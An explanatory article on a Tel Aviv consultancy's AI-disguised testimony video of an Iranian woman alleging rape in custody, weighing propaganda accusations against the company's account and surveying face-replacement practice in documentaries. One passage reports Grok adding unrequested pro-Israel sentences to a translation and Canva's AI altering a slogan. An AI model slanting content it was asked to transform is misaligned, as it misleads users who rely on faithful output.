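# Generative AI for Good and its AI-made testimony videos of Iranian women alleging sexual assault

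## The company, the videos and the events around them

Generative AI for Good is a Tel Aviv consultancy that runs social campaigns using generative AI. In March 2026 it released a video in which an Iranian woman, under the pseudonym Maral, describes being raped in the custody of Iranian security forces. The face in the video is synthetic. Six weeks later The Canary, a left-wing British news site, accused the company of making deepfakes to help the American and Israeli war on Iran. The Australian commentator Caitlin Johnstone repeated the charge in *Three Recent Examples of AI Being Used for Empire Propaganda* (2026), referring to "supposedly real women". The company says that real survivors speak in its videos and that AI only hides their identities. As of early December 2026, neither side appears to have published proof that outsiders could check. No independent body is on record as having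 confirmed Maral's identity, and the company's accusers have produced no evidence that she was invented.

### The consultancy and its founder

Shiran Mlamdovsky Somech founded and runs the company. The JC (2025) called it a "tech consultancy", and the note under an opinion piece by Mlamdovsky Somech in the Israeli business daily Calcalist describes it as an "innovation and strategy company". Both labels suggest a firm that designs campaigns, and at least some of its technology comes from other companies. ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic speech, gave it free access to voice software for the survivors' project, according to Leibowitz's *ElevenLabs partnership with Generative AI for Good launched at United Nations*.

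The firm grew out of a campaign against domestic violence. In an interview published as CTech's *Generative AI for Good* (2025), Mlamdovsky Somech described animating pictures of women whose partners had murdered them, so that the women seemed to tell their own stories to the Israeli public. She left her job to work on the campaign, which went viral. The firm then took on projects about human trafficking and Holocaust commemoration. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, it also took up what CTech calls "the Jewish and Israeli narrative". In one project, made in English and German, it acted as the voice of two children held hostage in Gaza. The company's accusers rely heavily on this part of its record.

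The people on screen in those projects were dead or in captivity, so somebody else must have supplied their words. In its work with survivors, the company says, a living witness gives the account and the software changes how she appears. Anyone who knew only the earlier campaigns could easily miss this difference.

Mlamdovsky Somech told CTech that her company works with "what people refer to as a deep fake", a term her critics use against her. She called it a "dangerous and risky technology" that the company uses for good.

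### Hearing Their Voices

The survivors' project, Hearing Their Voices, presents testimony about conflict-related sexual violence, the UN's term for rape and similar abuse linked to a conflict. The company launched it on 9 December 2025 at the Palais des Nations, the UN's headquarters in Geneva. The company organised the launch with the United Nations Institute for Training and Research (UNITAR) and the Kigali Genocide Memorial in Rwanda, according to the event's concept note, *AI for Peace* (UNITAR, 2025). WoPAI (2025), a women's organisation that co-sponsored the event, later reported that it had taken place and listed Microsoft and ElevenLabs among more than two dozen other sponsors.

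Before the launch, The JC reported that five women would be heard there and mentioned Druze, Yazidi and Ukrainian survivors, but no Iranian. The protests that Maral says led to her arrest began nineteen days after the Geneva event, and Mlamdovsky Somech had told CTech earlier in 2025 that she was preparing a project on gender-based violence in conflict. The company therefore cannot have devised Hearing Their Voices in response to the Iranian crackdown or the war of 2026. These dates do not show why it added an Iranian case when it did.

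### Maral's testimony

The company released Maral's video on 9 March 2026 together with Iran House, an organisation for survivors of trauma and political violence founded by Azadeh Afsahi. The fullest report of the video is *‘I Am Not Afraid’*, from the Iranian diaspora news site Kayhan Life. Maral says that security forces detained her and a number of other women during the crackdown, and that men at the detention site raped them in groups over the course of a week. She says that she left detention in a severe mental crisis. She closes by speaking of the strength of Iranian women.

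A second report, JNS's *If equally repressive regime takes over Islamic Republic, Iranian women will suffer*, gives her age as 34 and differs from Kayhan Life's report on some details. In Kayhan Life's report, she describes attackers who spoke Arabic and included Afghans as well as Iranians, and says she later came to believe they were members of the Fatemiyoun, an Afghan Shia militia. JNS describes them as "Iranian members of a Shiite Afghan militia". Kayhan Life places the events in the January crackdown, while JNS places them during the uprising "in late December 2025". Differences of this size can easily arise when two reporters condense one recording, and they do not count against the witness. But anyone testing the account for consistency should work from the recording itself, in the language she spoke.

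Accounts differ on where the video was shown. Kayhan Life said that it would feature in connection with "Voice of Iranian Women: Pathways to Justice and Rights", a side event in New York during the yearly session of the UN Commission on the Status of Women. *Voices of Iranian Women and Other Reflections from CSW70*, by DuCharme, a nurse practitioner who attended that session, describes a panel of Iranian women now living in the United States and Canada, and mentions Iran House, but no video. JNS reports that Maral "spoke via prerecorded video" at another event, on 13 March, organised by the Dinah Project, an Israeli legal group that seeks prosecutions for sexual violence in war. JNS calls this "a U.N. event", which slightly overstates its UN status, since the concept note, The Dinah Project's *Roadmap to Accountability* (2026), gives the venue as the Czech Republic's mission to the UN and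 the occasion as the Commission's session. The showing on 13 March is the only one that a published report confirms.

Published coverage identifies only one Iranian woman presented by the project, Maral. Its critics nevertheless write in the plural. IBTimes UK's *Israeli-Linked Project Reportedly Using AI to Generate Fake Iranian Victims* embeds an X post of 21 April about "AI-generated portrayals of Iranian 'victims'", and Quds News Network's *Exposed* (2026), a strongly partisan attack on the company, refers to the testimonies of "entirely imagined women". None of them names a second woman or describes a second Iranian account. Kayhan Life lists the countries the project covers as Syria, Iraq, Ukraine, Israel, Rwanda "and now Iran", which suggests that Maral was the first Iranian. The company may have released other Iranian testimonies that no outlet has picked up. Based on the published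 coverage, the dispute about fake Iranian victims is over whether Maral exists and said what is attributed to her.

### From the June war to the April accusations

Israel and Iran fought a first, short war in June 2025. By 18 June the Iranian government had imposed a near-total internet blackout on much of the country. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed far more AI-generated content during this war than in earlier ones. Protests began in late December over economic hardship, and DW reported that security forces fired on protesters and beat them. The worst killing came on 8 and 9 January, in what Human Rights Watch (2026) calls "countrywide massacres". It puts reported arrests in the tens of thousands and describes torture in detention.

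Nobody has a precise death toll. The Iranian authorities' own figure is over 3,100, according to DW. *The Real Iranian Women Protesters Trump Made Look Synthetic* (Alimardani, 2026) reports that the Human Rights Activists News Agency, which documents abuses in Iran, had confirmed more than 6,700 deaths by April and was investigating another 11,744 cases. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) reports that the agency has since compiled a 1,350-page record of the crackdown, with names. None of this documentation relies on Maral's video, so the killings and mass arrests would be just as well documented if the video turned out to be an invention.

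The second war began on 28 February 2026 with Israeli and American airstrikes. Within four days it had drawn in more than ten countries, a fact-finding mission reported to the UN Human Rights Council. On the first day, American strikes hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Iranian authorities put the death toll there at around 170, most of them schoolchildren, according to Alimardani and Rigot.

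| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 13–25 June 2025 | War between Israel and Iran | UN Human Rights Council |
| 2 October 2025 | Researchers expose PRISONBREAK, a covert network urging Iranians to revolt | IBTimes UK |
| 9 December 2025 | Launch of Hearing Their Voices in Geneva | WoPAI |
| 28 December 2025 | Start of the mass arrests of protesters | Human Rights Watch |
| 8–9 January 2026 | Massacres of protesters across Iran | Human Rights Watch |
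| 28 February 2026 | Start of the Israeli and American airstrikes | UN Human Rights Council |
| 9 March 2026 | Release of Maral's video | Kayhan Life |
| 13 March 2026 | Maral's video at the Dinah Project's event in New York | JNS |
| 21 April 2026 | Donald Trump's post about eight Iranian women; X post accusing the company | Alimardani; IBTimes UK |
| 22 April 2026 | The Canary's article | The Canary |
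| 28 April 2026 | Johnstone's article | Johnstone |

Maral's video came out nine days into a war whose supporters were citing the Iranian state's brutality, and much of the suspicion about the video stems from that timing. Kayhan Life ties the release to the UN Commission's session in New York, which is another possible explanation. The release could have been timed for the war, the session or both, and the date alone isn't enough to tell which.

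The accusations came in a burst that began on 21 April, when Iranian women and AI were already in the news. That morning, hours before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet in Islamabad, President Trump shared a post with a collage of eight women's faces and asked Iran's leaders to release them. The post claimed that Iran was about to hang all eight. Iran's judiciary denied this the same day, and Alimardani found a confirmed death sentence for only one of the women. Many people also thought the pictures looked artificial. Quds News Network discussed Generative AI for Good immediately after this episode. It acknowledged that the company may not have been "directly behind" the story of the eight women, and it offered no evidence linking the company to the collage.

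In the X post of the same day, a user posting as Abier wrote that the company had held a conference in New York "last week", which would be mid-April. The New York events that other sources describe took place in March. Either Abier had the date wrong or there was another, little-documented event.

### Four terms

A **deepfake** is a realistic video, image or audio recording made or altered with AI. On 23 June 2025 Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners. Minutes after the bombing began, an account in the PRISONBREAK network posted a clip that appeared to show a direct hit on the prison's entrance. The clip was a deepfake, as IBTimes UK recounts, although the attack was real. Calling a clip a deepfake therefore describes how it was made, not whether the event it depicts took place.

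An **AI-generated face**, or avatar, is a synthetic face shown in place of a speaker's own. In Maral's case, Kayhan Life says that the organisers used AI to "recreate her appearance" while keeping her real voice and words. Viewers cannot tell from such a face whether there is a real witness behind it, so the video alone cannot settle the dispute.

An **AI-enhanced image** starts from a real photograph. Alimardani judges that Trump's collage used real photographs of documented political prisoners, and that someone had smoothed the faces and added stylised black backgrounds, probably with AI. Soon afterwards, Iran's embassy in South Africa mocked Trump with a similar-looking grid of eight women who do not exist, and credited ChatGPT.

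An **influence operation** is an organised attempt to shape what a target audience believes or does, often under false identities. PRISONBREAK, which used more than fifty fake profiles on X, is one. Citizen Lab (2025), the University of Toronto research group that exposed it, thinks an Israeli government body, or a private subcontractor working closely with one, most likely ran it. Influence operations can spread true material as well as false, and many people make deepfakes without belonging to one. The charge against Generative AI for Good therefore combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that the testimony doesn't come from a real survivor. The second is that the video serves a campaign for war, which genuine testimony could also do.

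The company made Maral's video with AI and says so. The video is unverified because no outsider has publicly confirmed the woman's identity or her account. The claim that it is fabricated, meaning that somebody invented her or her words, remains an allegation.

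## The accusation that the videos are war propaganda

The Canary published its article on 22 April 2026, one day after Abier's post on X. Six days later, Johnstone quoted two passages from it and summarised its account of the company's staff. In the first, The Canary wrote that the company claims to use deepfakes for positive ends, and that "positive" "appears to mean" helping an illegal American and Israeli war on Iran. In the second, it responded to the company's statement that survivors testify "in their real voice, without revealing their identity" by saying that Israel and its "mouthpieces" had used false allegations of rape and other atrocities on 7 October 2023 to justify what The Canary calls genocide in Gaza.

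Neither passage states outright that the Iranian women do not exist. The Canary placed the company's claim beside a charge about an earlier war and let readers connect the two. It also gave Johnstone's account of three people at the company: the creative director, who promotes what Johnstone calls the "discredited narrative" of mass rape on 7 October; a marketing manager, who served in the Israeli army's "Psychotechnical Headquarter"; and the founder, Mlamdovsky Somech, who said in early 2024 that "Artificial intelligence is a secret weapon of ours".

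Taken together, the facts give the accusation real force. The company's staff take Israel's side, and its founder talks about AI as a weapon. During Israel's war with Iran, the company released a video depicting terrible crimes by Iran's security forces, then asked the public to accept that the woman giving the testimony is real without being able to see her.

The accusation spread quickly, but with little new reporting. Consortium News, an American opinion and news site, republished Johnstone's article on 29 April as *Imperial Propaganda Brought to You by AI*, and Transcend Media Service, a peace-studies site, republished it on 4 May. The wording about the company is the same in all three versions. These versions and The Canary's original article all draw on a single piece of research into the company.

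### Johnstone's burden of proof

Johnstone added an argument about what the public should believe in the meantime. Some of it is implicit, and it depends partly on The Canary's passage about 7 October. Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. During a war with Iran, an Israeli company is releasing AI videos in which anonymous Iranian women describe sexual abuse by their government.
2. Israel has used false atrocity stories to justify a war before.
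3. The people who run the company are partisans of Israel.
4. The line between protecting a real victim with AI and inventing one with AI is "far too nebulous to be taken seriously".

She concludes that people should consider the videos "a deceitful propaganda operation until proven otherwise".

There are good reasons to hold the videos to a demanding standard of evidence. False atrocity stories can help to start or prolong a war, and corrections tend to come after the damage. The company and its partner, Iran House, know whether Maral exists and who she is, while the audience knows only what they publish, so it seems fair to ask them to produce the evidence.

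But the conclusion goes further than that. The fourth premise gives viewers a reason to withhold belief, which is compatible with Maral being real, whereas "deceitful" implies that somebody is lying. To show that, Johnstone needs the other premises to make fabrication more likely than not, and it is hard to see how they could, because all of them would be just as true if a real survivor had recorded the testimony. A company that wants to publicise Iranian abuses has a motive to invent a victim, but it has the same motive to look for a real one, and the Iranian state had just arrested tens of thousands of people.

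The argument also relies heavily on nationality. Johnstone writes that the technology is especially untrustworthy "in the hands of wildly biased Israelis". Some bias at this company is easy to document, but being Israeli is poor evidence of it. One of the best-documented deceptions of this kind was an Israeli-funded campaign that used fake Persian-speaking accounts to promote Reza Pahlavi, the son of Iran's last shah. IBTimes UK recounts that the Israeli newspapers Haaretz and TheMarker exposed it.

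The obvious way to show that an anonymous witness exists is to name her, but the company says it uses avatars because identification could put survivors' lives at risk, according to The JC's *Survivors of sexual assault in war given voice safely by Israeli tech*. A trusted outsider could check the witness's identity in private. Johnstone does not say whether she would accept that, or what other proof would satisfy her, so her presumption could in practice last forever.

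Her article discusses the company alongside two other examples. An AI feature in the design program Canva changed "cats for Palestine" to "cats for Ukraine". Grok, the AI built into X, translated a Spanish post asking for opinions of Israel and added sentences praising the country. Canva says it has fixed the fault, and somebody removed Grok's translation. Users caught both errors because they could compare the output with the original. In Maral's case, the original would be the recording of the woman with her own face, which the company has an obvious reason to keep private. The Canva and Grok cases show that AI output can distort political material, but they don't help establish whether that happened in a video whose source outsiders can't inspect.

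Johnstone thought none of the three examples was especially significant on its own. She called them "ham-fisted" and too obvious to do much damage, and she worried more that later propaganda would be harder to spot.

### The precedent of 7 October

The argument from past atrocity stories is partly right. Two UN bodies reported in 2024 on sexual violence during the Hamas-led attack. Pramila Patten, the UN's special representative on sexual violence in conflict, led a mission to Israel and published her findings that March. She found reasonable grounds to believe that attackers had committed sexual violence, including rape and gang rape, in at least three places: the Nova music festival and its surroundings, a nearby road, and Kibbutz Re'im. She also reported clear and convincing information that captors had subjected some hostages in Gaza to sexual violence, including rape.

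Patten's team judged at least two widely repeated allegations of sexual violence at Kibbutz Be'eri to be unfounded, including a heavily publicised one about a pregnant woman. Her mission was not a full investigation, and she said one would be needed to establish how widespread the violence had been.

The second body, a commission of inquiry set up by the UN Human Rights Council, reported in June 2024 that it had documented cases indicative of sexual violence at several sites. It said it could not independently verify allegations of rape because it lacked access to victims, witnesses and crime scenes and because the Israeli authorities had obstructed its work. It also rejected some specific allegations as false, inaccurate or inconsistent with other evidence.

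So The Canary has a basis for saying that false allegations circulated after 7 October. The obstruction the commission described is another reason not to take Israeli claims on trust. But "discredited narrative" is wrong if it means that the sexual violence did not happen, and Johnstone supports the phrase only with a link to a YouTube video. She would have a stronger case if she disputed the word "mass", since neither UN body gave a figure for the rapes.

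Anyone who had applied her rule to Israeli claims in late 2023 would have rejected the false stories from Be'eri, and probably the accounts of rape at the festival as well, because the rule depends on who is speaking and the same side was spreading both. Patten and the commission had to separate them by examining particular allegations. That method is slow and does not settle Maral's case, but it is the only part of the precedent that applies to it.

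The false stories about 7 October also came from other people, and neither Johnstone nor Quds News Network attributes any of them to Generative AI for Good. They link the company to those stories by nationality and political sympathy. The company does have an interest in the subject. In 2025 Mlamdovsky Somech told CTech that her planned project on sexual violence in conflict would include the October attacks.

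### The founder on AI and war

Johnstone does not identify the interview in which Mlamdovsky Somech called AI a secret weapon. Johnstone quotes only that sentence directly. The surrounding words, about helping the military "online and on the ground" in the information war over Gaza, could be someone else's interpretation of what Mlamdovsky Somech said. If the date is right, she made the remark about two years before Maral's video, and it concerned a different war.

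The founder's signed articles leave little doubt that she thinks this way. Early in the Gaza war, Mlamdovsky Somech wrote in *Generative AI called up for duty* that AI was "a key tool in the war over people’s consciousness and narratives" and that the real fight was taking place in a digital world "where we all become soldiers and fighters". Neither Johnstone nor Quds News Network quotes this article, although it supports their case better than most of what they do quote.

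Much of it surveys other people's wartime projects, such as volunteers using face recognition to search for missing people and others making calming videos for children. The section on public diplomacy describes a website that employees of AI21 Labs, an Israeli AI company, had built to collect and translate testimonies from the war. At first only organisations engaged in advocacy could see the testimonies, including the Israeli army spokesperson's unit and the foreign ministry. Mlamdovsky Somech listed the project with evident approval. She therefore saw early on how useful testimony could be to a state's public relations, though nothing in her description suggests that the testimonies were false.

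The founder did distinguish people who make deepfakes to spread fake news and fear from those who use AI for "a broad and positive impact". One of her good examples was a "personal" birthday message from Taylor Swift that a volunteer had made for a girl who woke up to rocket fire on 7 October. The message was kind, and few people would call it propaganda, but Swift had not sent it. So in this article at least, the founder was judging synthetic speech more by its purpose than by whether the person had said the words.

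She showed the same readiness in a June 2024 piece for The Jerusalem Post, *Combatting antisemitism using dynamic and impressive generative AI methods*. She proposed an AI version of Martin Luther King Jr., trained on his texts and on research about him, that could talk to students as if he were alive. She suggested that students might ask it about the significance of founding the State of Israel. The program would then attribute new sentences on a current political question to a man who died in 1968. Critics could cite this proposal as strong evidence that she is comfortable with invented speech.

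In that piece she also discussed "All Eyes on Rafah", an AI-generated picture of rows of tents that had been shared more than 47 million times in solidarity with Palestinians. She thought pro-Israel campaigners should learn from its simple design and from how it suited the platforms' rules. She concluded that generative AI had "tremendous potential to combat Israel's delegitimization".

But the article contains the best evidence in her favour. The makers of the videos about the two child hostages tried to head off a backlash against deepfakes by explaining in the videos that they had used AI because the children could not speak for themselves. The children's grandfather publicly supported the videos. She says the makers of a 2023 Holocaust project worked from historical photographs and authentic testimonies. She told CTech in 2025 that audiences should know "what is fake, what is not". None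 of the earlier projects that she and the press describe presents an invented person as real, so if the company made Maral up, it broke with its own practice.

She also used military language about her earlier projects against antisemitism. In September 2024 her company held a conference in Tel Aviv called "Hack the Hate" with an association of veterans of Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. The Jerusalem Post quoted her as saying, "We're adjusting the world for the new battlefield." The battle was against online hatred of Jews, and the panels covered Holocaust education and how to detect disinformation. Her company and the veterans' association cooperated in writing the article, so the phrase can't be blamed on a hostile reporter.

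She went further in an interview for JNS's *New AI tools emerge to combat antisemitism*. She compared the fight against antisemitism to David and Goliath, with 15 million Jews against "2 billion Muslims, not counting far-right groups", and said that "Our slingshot is technology". The comparison treats the world's Muslims as one hostile camp, and critics can fairly cite it as evidence of bias in someone who now presents the testimony of women from a mostly Muslim country. In the same interview she said that AI could help "mold the narrative and keep the narrative unbiased", two aims that may conflict. She also worried that AI systems were already producing inaccurate profiles of Holocaust survivors, and wanted archives digitised to prevent this.

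Quds News Network relies most on Mlamdovsky Somech's opinion piece in Calcalist and misrepresents part of it. It quotes her use of George Orwell's line about controlling the past, followed by her question about rewriting history at the touch of a button, as though these revealed an ambition. In the English version, *Generative AI*, she offers both as a warning. She then discusses the "serious risks" of the technology, a UNESCO report on threats to Holocaust memory, and more than 20 influence operations that OpenAI had exposed. Quds also writes that her company treats misinformation "not as a threat" but as an arena in which states compete. In the article, however, she calls disinformation an existential threat to Israel and asks for regulation and tools that flag fake content.

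Other quotations from the piece are accurate. She wants Israel to use AI to create "positive narratives" and to monitor hostile content. She also calls generative AI "both a shield and a sword for Israel", which Quds did not quote. She names Iran, with Russia and China, among the countries whose use of AI for propaganda threatens Israel's existence and security. This passage is the most relevant to the dispute because it shows that she regarded Iran as an opponent in an information war well before the January crackdown.

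All this makes the claim about purpose plausible. The founder has said repeatedly, under her own name, that she believes emotionally powerful AI content can help Israel, and she has probably noticed that Maral's story reflects badly on Israel's enemy. She also has a long record of work on violence against women that began before the Gaza war, so she may well have both motives. Her statements are much weaker evidence of fabrication, because they give a possible motive for wanting such a video but don't show that she invented the woman in it.

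### The staff

The evidence about her colleagues is weaker, and Quds News Network took it largely from LinkedIn. The marketing manager did "psychotechnical" work during her military service. The word normally refers to aptitude testing, and the Israeli army uses it for the tests and interviews with which it grades conscripts, so she more likely worked in personnel selection than in propaganda. It sounds sinister mainly because it resembles "psychological warfare". Military service is also compulsory for most Jewish Israelis, so almost any company in Tel Aviv would employ people who have served.

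Quds found it suspicious that the creative director describes her work as "turning human stories into action" and making stories that "move people", but a fundraiser for a children's hospital might use the same language. Her views on 7 October are some indication of her politics, but given the UN findings, believing that rapes took place that day is not a sign of dishonesty. Quds also said that the wider team trained in analytics, finance and strategic communication, which it called fields "often linked" to influence campaigns, but consultancies usually recruit from those fields too.

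### What other outlets added

Quds News Network made the strongest claim about the women themselves, that they are "entirely imagined". The same article says that the testimonies "cannot be independently fact-checked" and that many of them lack verifiable evidence. If so, Quds cannot have checked them either, and the article gives no other evidence that the women are imaginary, such as a leaked script or an account from a former employee. The caption under a still from the video is more careful and refers to "an alleged Iranian victim".

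The article links the company to Trump's post about the eight women. Quds notes that exiled opponents of the Iranian government, like the judiciary, rejected the post's claim, and suggests that the story came from a coordinated Israeli strategy. Its first evidence for an Israeli origin is that an "Israeli figure" wrote the post that Trump shared. Eyal Yakoby wrote it, and Alimardani identifies him as a 23-year-old American pro-Israel activist. Quds got both his name and his nationality wrong. Without this evidence, the article's only grounds for linking the company to the story are that it is Israeli and uses AI.

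Quds also reports that one of the company's projects featured as an example of a "good deepfake" in NATO discussions of "cognitive warfare", the attempt to influence how people think and perceive events. Quds does not name the project, but it is probably the campaign about murdered Israeli women, which CTech and The Jerusalem Post both connect with NATO. A campaign against domestic violence is weak evidence about how the company would treat an Iranian witness, though NATO's interest is reasonable to ask about.

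IBTimes UK claimed more in its headline than in its article. The headline describes an "Israeli-Linked Project Reportedly Using AI to Generate Fake Iranian Victims" to win support for regime change, so readers would expect an article about Generative AI for Good. But the article's own paragraphs describe PRISONBREAK and the campaign for Pahlavi, and never mention the company. Its name appears only in an embedded post by Abier, who also calls the company an "Israeli-linked project" and says it wants to "stir support for regime change". The similar wording suggests that the headline came from the post.

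Abier's post is less definite than the headline. Its quotation marks around "victims" express disbelief, but the phrase "AI-generated portrayals" is close to the company's own description of its method. IBTimes UK turned this into "fake victims" and added "reportedly", although the article cites no report that says so. The article also embedded a second post, in which the American commentator Owen Shroyer asked why a group of people all had the same professional-looking headshot. He was apparently referring to the women in Trump's collage, a separate set of images with a different origin.

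Citizen Lab published its PRISONBREAK report, the research the IBTimes UK article relies on, before Hearing Their Voices launched, so the report could not have supported the article's headline.

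## The company's account: real survivors behind AI-made faces

Five days after The Canary's article, Mlamdovsky Somech described her method at a women's conference run by the Israeli news site Ynet and the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. She said that the words and the testimony are real, that "sometimes the voice is real", and that "only the face is AI-based". She said the company had "no other way" to let these women speak without endangering them. Ynetnews reported her remarks in *Oct. 7 sexual violence was 'not random, but a real strategy'*. They are the closest the company has come to a public reply, but she does not appear to have mentioned the accusations or Iran.

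The company does not seem to have replied directly to the charge. Quds News Network and IBTimes UK published no comment from it and did not say whether they had asked for one. Its silence is weak evidence either way, since a small consultancy might reasonably decide that answering would only spread the charge.

### The case for a synthetic face

Survivors of sexual violence in war have several reasons to stay out of sight. Mlamdovsky Somech listed stigma, fear of punishment and shame to The JC before the Geneva launch. At the April conference, Sawsan Kheir, a researcher at the University of Haifa, spoke about Suwayda in Syria, where accounts of rape have recently begun to emerge. She said speaking about such things is "almost impossible" in a very conservative society. Maral would face a further danger, because the government whose forces she accuses is still in power and could arrest her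 again or target her relatives.

A survivor can stay anonymous without AI, though. Amnesty International (2023) reported on rape by Iranian forces during the "Woman, Life, Freedom" uprising and used abstract artwork inspired by the testimonies on the report's cover. On film, a blur or a silhouette can hide a face. So "no other way" is too strong if it refers only to safety. The better argument for a synthetic face is that the audience can watch its expression change as the witness speaks.

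The American director David France came to this view while making *Welcome to Chechnya* (2020), a documentary about LGBTQ people fleeing persecution in the Russian republic of Chechnya. He told Coyle, of the Associated Press, that the older ways of masking witnesses were "dehumanizing" and that people speaking from behind a curtain did not get the empathy their story deserved. The BBC objected to blurring for another reason when it disguised members of Alcoholics Anonymous for a documentary in 2022. It explained in Partnership on AI's *How the BBC used face swapping to anonymize interviewees* (2024) that hiding a face in the usual way can make some viewers think of a "perpetrator".

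France also wanted evidence that a replaced face would not repel viewers. Researchers at Dartmouth College showed more than 100 students four versions of a clip: one with the whole face replaced, one with the person's own eyes kept, one with the person made to look like a cartoon, and one unaltered. According to Dartmouth's *Lab Helps Film Disguise Persecuted Activists* (2020), the students consistently judged the full replacement the most natural. France told Hogg, who covered the film for a visual effects magazine, that the full replacement also scored slightly higher for empathy than an unaltered face.

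The study is good evidence that viewers can accept a replaced face, but none of its four versions used a blur or a silhouette, so it doesn't show whether viewers respond more to a replaced face than to those older methods. The BBC did not test its audience either. So far, the claim that a synthetic face wins more sympathy is based mostly on the judgement of film-makers, who may well be right.

### How others have disguised witnesses

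France's team filmed 22 volunteers, most of them LGBTQ activists in New York, and used machine learning to lay their faces over those of the people in the film. The new faces closely matched the original expressions, and other voices replaced the real ones.

The people in the film agreed to take part only if they could approve the disguise. When France showed them finished scenes, they noticed details the team had missed, such as a jacket that had been a gift and a piece of family jewellery. One man's head shape could have given him away. The team kept the original footage on encrypted drives and edited it on computers that had never been connected to the internet.

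France was equally careful to show viewers that the faces had been changed. An opening title card explained that people fleeing for their lives had been "digitally disguised", and the team left a soft halo around each replaced face to mark the change. In befores & afters' *How 'Welcome to Chechnya' used A.I. and machine learning techniques* (2021), he and his effects supervisor describe exaggerating the halo in roughly the first 20 shots. The editor cut dialogue from that part so that viewers would look at the faces instead of reading subtitles. Later in the film, one man's disguise dissolves during a press conference at which he gave his real name, Maxim Lapunov, so viewers could connect at least one of the disguised people with someone who had already gone public.

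The BBC disclosed its face swaps more plainly. A narrator explained the technique at the start, and a caption appeared whenever an interviewee with a changed face came on screen. The programme-makers got each person's consent to the face swap before filming.

CBC News, the Canadian public broadcaster, also considered giving a confidential source an AI-made face, but decided against it. The source was a teacher who had lost tens of thousands of dollars to a romance fraud and had not told his family. The producers liked the technology because it would preserve his tone and emotion. But CBC's standards office did not know how the software company would handle the original video, and it worried that the new face might resemble a real person or accidentally identify the source. It also thought viewers would form an impression of his personality from a face that wasn't his, even if the video was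 labelled. CBC has since ruled out AI-generated faces and voices for confidential sources, as it explains in Partnership on AI's *How CBC News decided against using AI* (2024).

The company's basic method is therefore respectable but contested. CBC's worry about the original video would be more serious in Maral's case, because Iran's security services would have a strong motive to find a woman who accuses them of rape, while few people would go to much trouble to identify a fraud victim.

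### How the company makes its videos

Much less information is available about how Hearing Their Voices was made. SIMA Studios' *Hearing Their Voices* (2026), published with an award to the project, says the company collected all the testimonies "ethically and with informed consent", but gives no details. The table draws on press reports and on statements by the company and its supporters. The company may have explained more on the project's own website.

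| Step | Published information | Undocumented |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting testimony | Survivors can offer their stories through the company's website, and it works with women's organisations and NGOs (The JC) | Who interviewed Maral, when and where |
| Consent | Survivors gave informed consent (SIMA Studios) | The terms, and whether survivors approve the finished film or can withdraw it |
| Editing | The results are short films (The JC) | How much the editors cut, and who decides |
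| Replacing the face | AI was used to "recreate her appearance" (Kayhan Life) | The software, and whether Maral's own expressions control the new face |
| Treating the voice | Some voices are real, and synthetic ones translate testimony into English (Ynetnews; The JC) | Who checks the translations |
| Adding footage | The films include footage from conflict areas (The JC) | Where the footage comes from, and whether it shows the events described |
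| Labelling | The founder says viewers should know what is real (CTech) | The wording and position of any label in Maral's video |

The missing detail about the face matters most because the main argument for using a face depends on it. Software can transfer a filmed person's expressions to someone else's face, as it did in *Welcome to Chechnya*, so that the person's own emotion shows. It can also animate a still picture to fit a sound recording, matching the lips to the words but supplying the rest of the expression itself. If the company used the second method, viewers moved by Maral's face would be responding to expressions she may never have made.

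Kayhan Life's phrase "recreate her appearance" could describe either method. Read literally, it could also mean that the new face looks like hers, which would fail to hide her identity. The company presumably made a different face, but this needs clarification.

The JC reports that the project includes testimony from children as well as adults, but no published account explains who consents for a child or what happens if the child later objects. Murad Code's *In Our Own Words* (2025), a guide to survivors' views for people who collect their testimony, treats survivors' control of their own story as equal in importance to informed consent. By that standard, a survivor should have a say in where her testimony goes as well as in whether to record it. The Israeli Dinah Project showed Maral's video at its event in New York. She may have welcomed that, but nothing published shows whether anyone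 asked her.

The added footage could mislead viewers even if the testimony is true. When a woman describes her arrest over pictures of soldiers in a street, viewers may assume they are seeing the street where she was arrested and the soldiers who arrested her. A caption giving the place and date of each clip would remove this problem. Quds News Network says the company mixes real and synthetic material to deceive, but it offers no evidence of that intention.

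ElevenLabs' *Supporting protected survivor testimony at the United Nations* describes the company's system as a "secure and survivor-centered storytelling pipeline". It does not explain where the original recordings are kept or whether they pass through ElevenLabs' computers. How the recordings are stored and handled could matter more to a witness in Maral's position than the quality of the disguise.

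### Speaking for the dead and for captives

Mlamdovsky Somech's earlier campaigns show how she has tried to keep her promise to tell audiences what is fake, and why that is harder with an anonymous witness.

The first campaign, Listen to My Voice, grew out of a meeting with a survivor. Mlamdovsky Somech wrote in Irish Tech News that the woman, whose husband had tried to kill her, went on to tell her story to the whole country. This led Mlamdovsky Somech to wonder what the women who had died would say if anyone could hear them. In November 2021 she and D-ID, an Israeli company that animates photographs, released videos of five women murdered by their partners.

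D-ID filmed well-known Israeli actresses playing the women and used its software to transfer the actresses' facial movements to photographs of the victims, its chief executive told NoCamels (2021), an Israeli technology site. The actresses also supplied the voices, according to Ynetnews' *'I was murdered'* (2021). Relatives helped write the scripts. In Partnership on AI's *How AI video company D-ID received consent to digitally resurrect victims*, D-ID says it sought agreement from the closest relatives and left out any woman whose family could not agree. It also concedes that people could mistake the project for disinformation, because the women "never uttered the scripted words".

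To prevent that, each woman in the videos introduced herself with "I was" and her name, and the campaign put disclaimers on its website and on every social media post. The videos drew 10 million views in three days. Mlamdovsky Somech reports about 1,000 clicks on helpline numbers and a risk questionnaire, and believes the campaign saved lives. The clicks alone can't show that it did, but they suggest some viewers thought about their own safety.

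After the attack of 7 October 2023, she started another campaign, Be Their Voice, which animated photographs of hostages in Gaza. In one video, three-year-old Yahel Shoham appears to plead, "I want to go home" (NoCamels, 2023). Yahel was a captive and had no part in making it. According to D-ID's account of the earlier campaign, relatives normally give consent for people who have been kidnapped. That may be the best available arrangement, but other people still decide what a child says.

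An AI label can be less useful to viewers when the witness is anonymous than when the victim is named. Anyone who doubted the video of Michal Sela, one of the five murdered women, could look up her death, since a court had convicted her husband of murder a month earlier. Viewers needed only a notice that AI had made the video. Viewers of Maral's video would learn from the same notice that her face is artificial, but they would still have no public record to consult about her. Even if the founder fully kept her promise about labelling, the label would not show whether a real survivor was behind the face.

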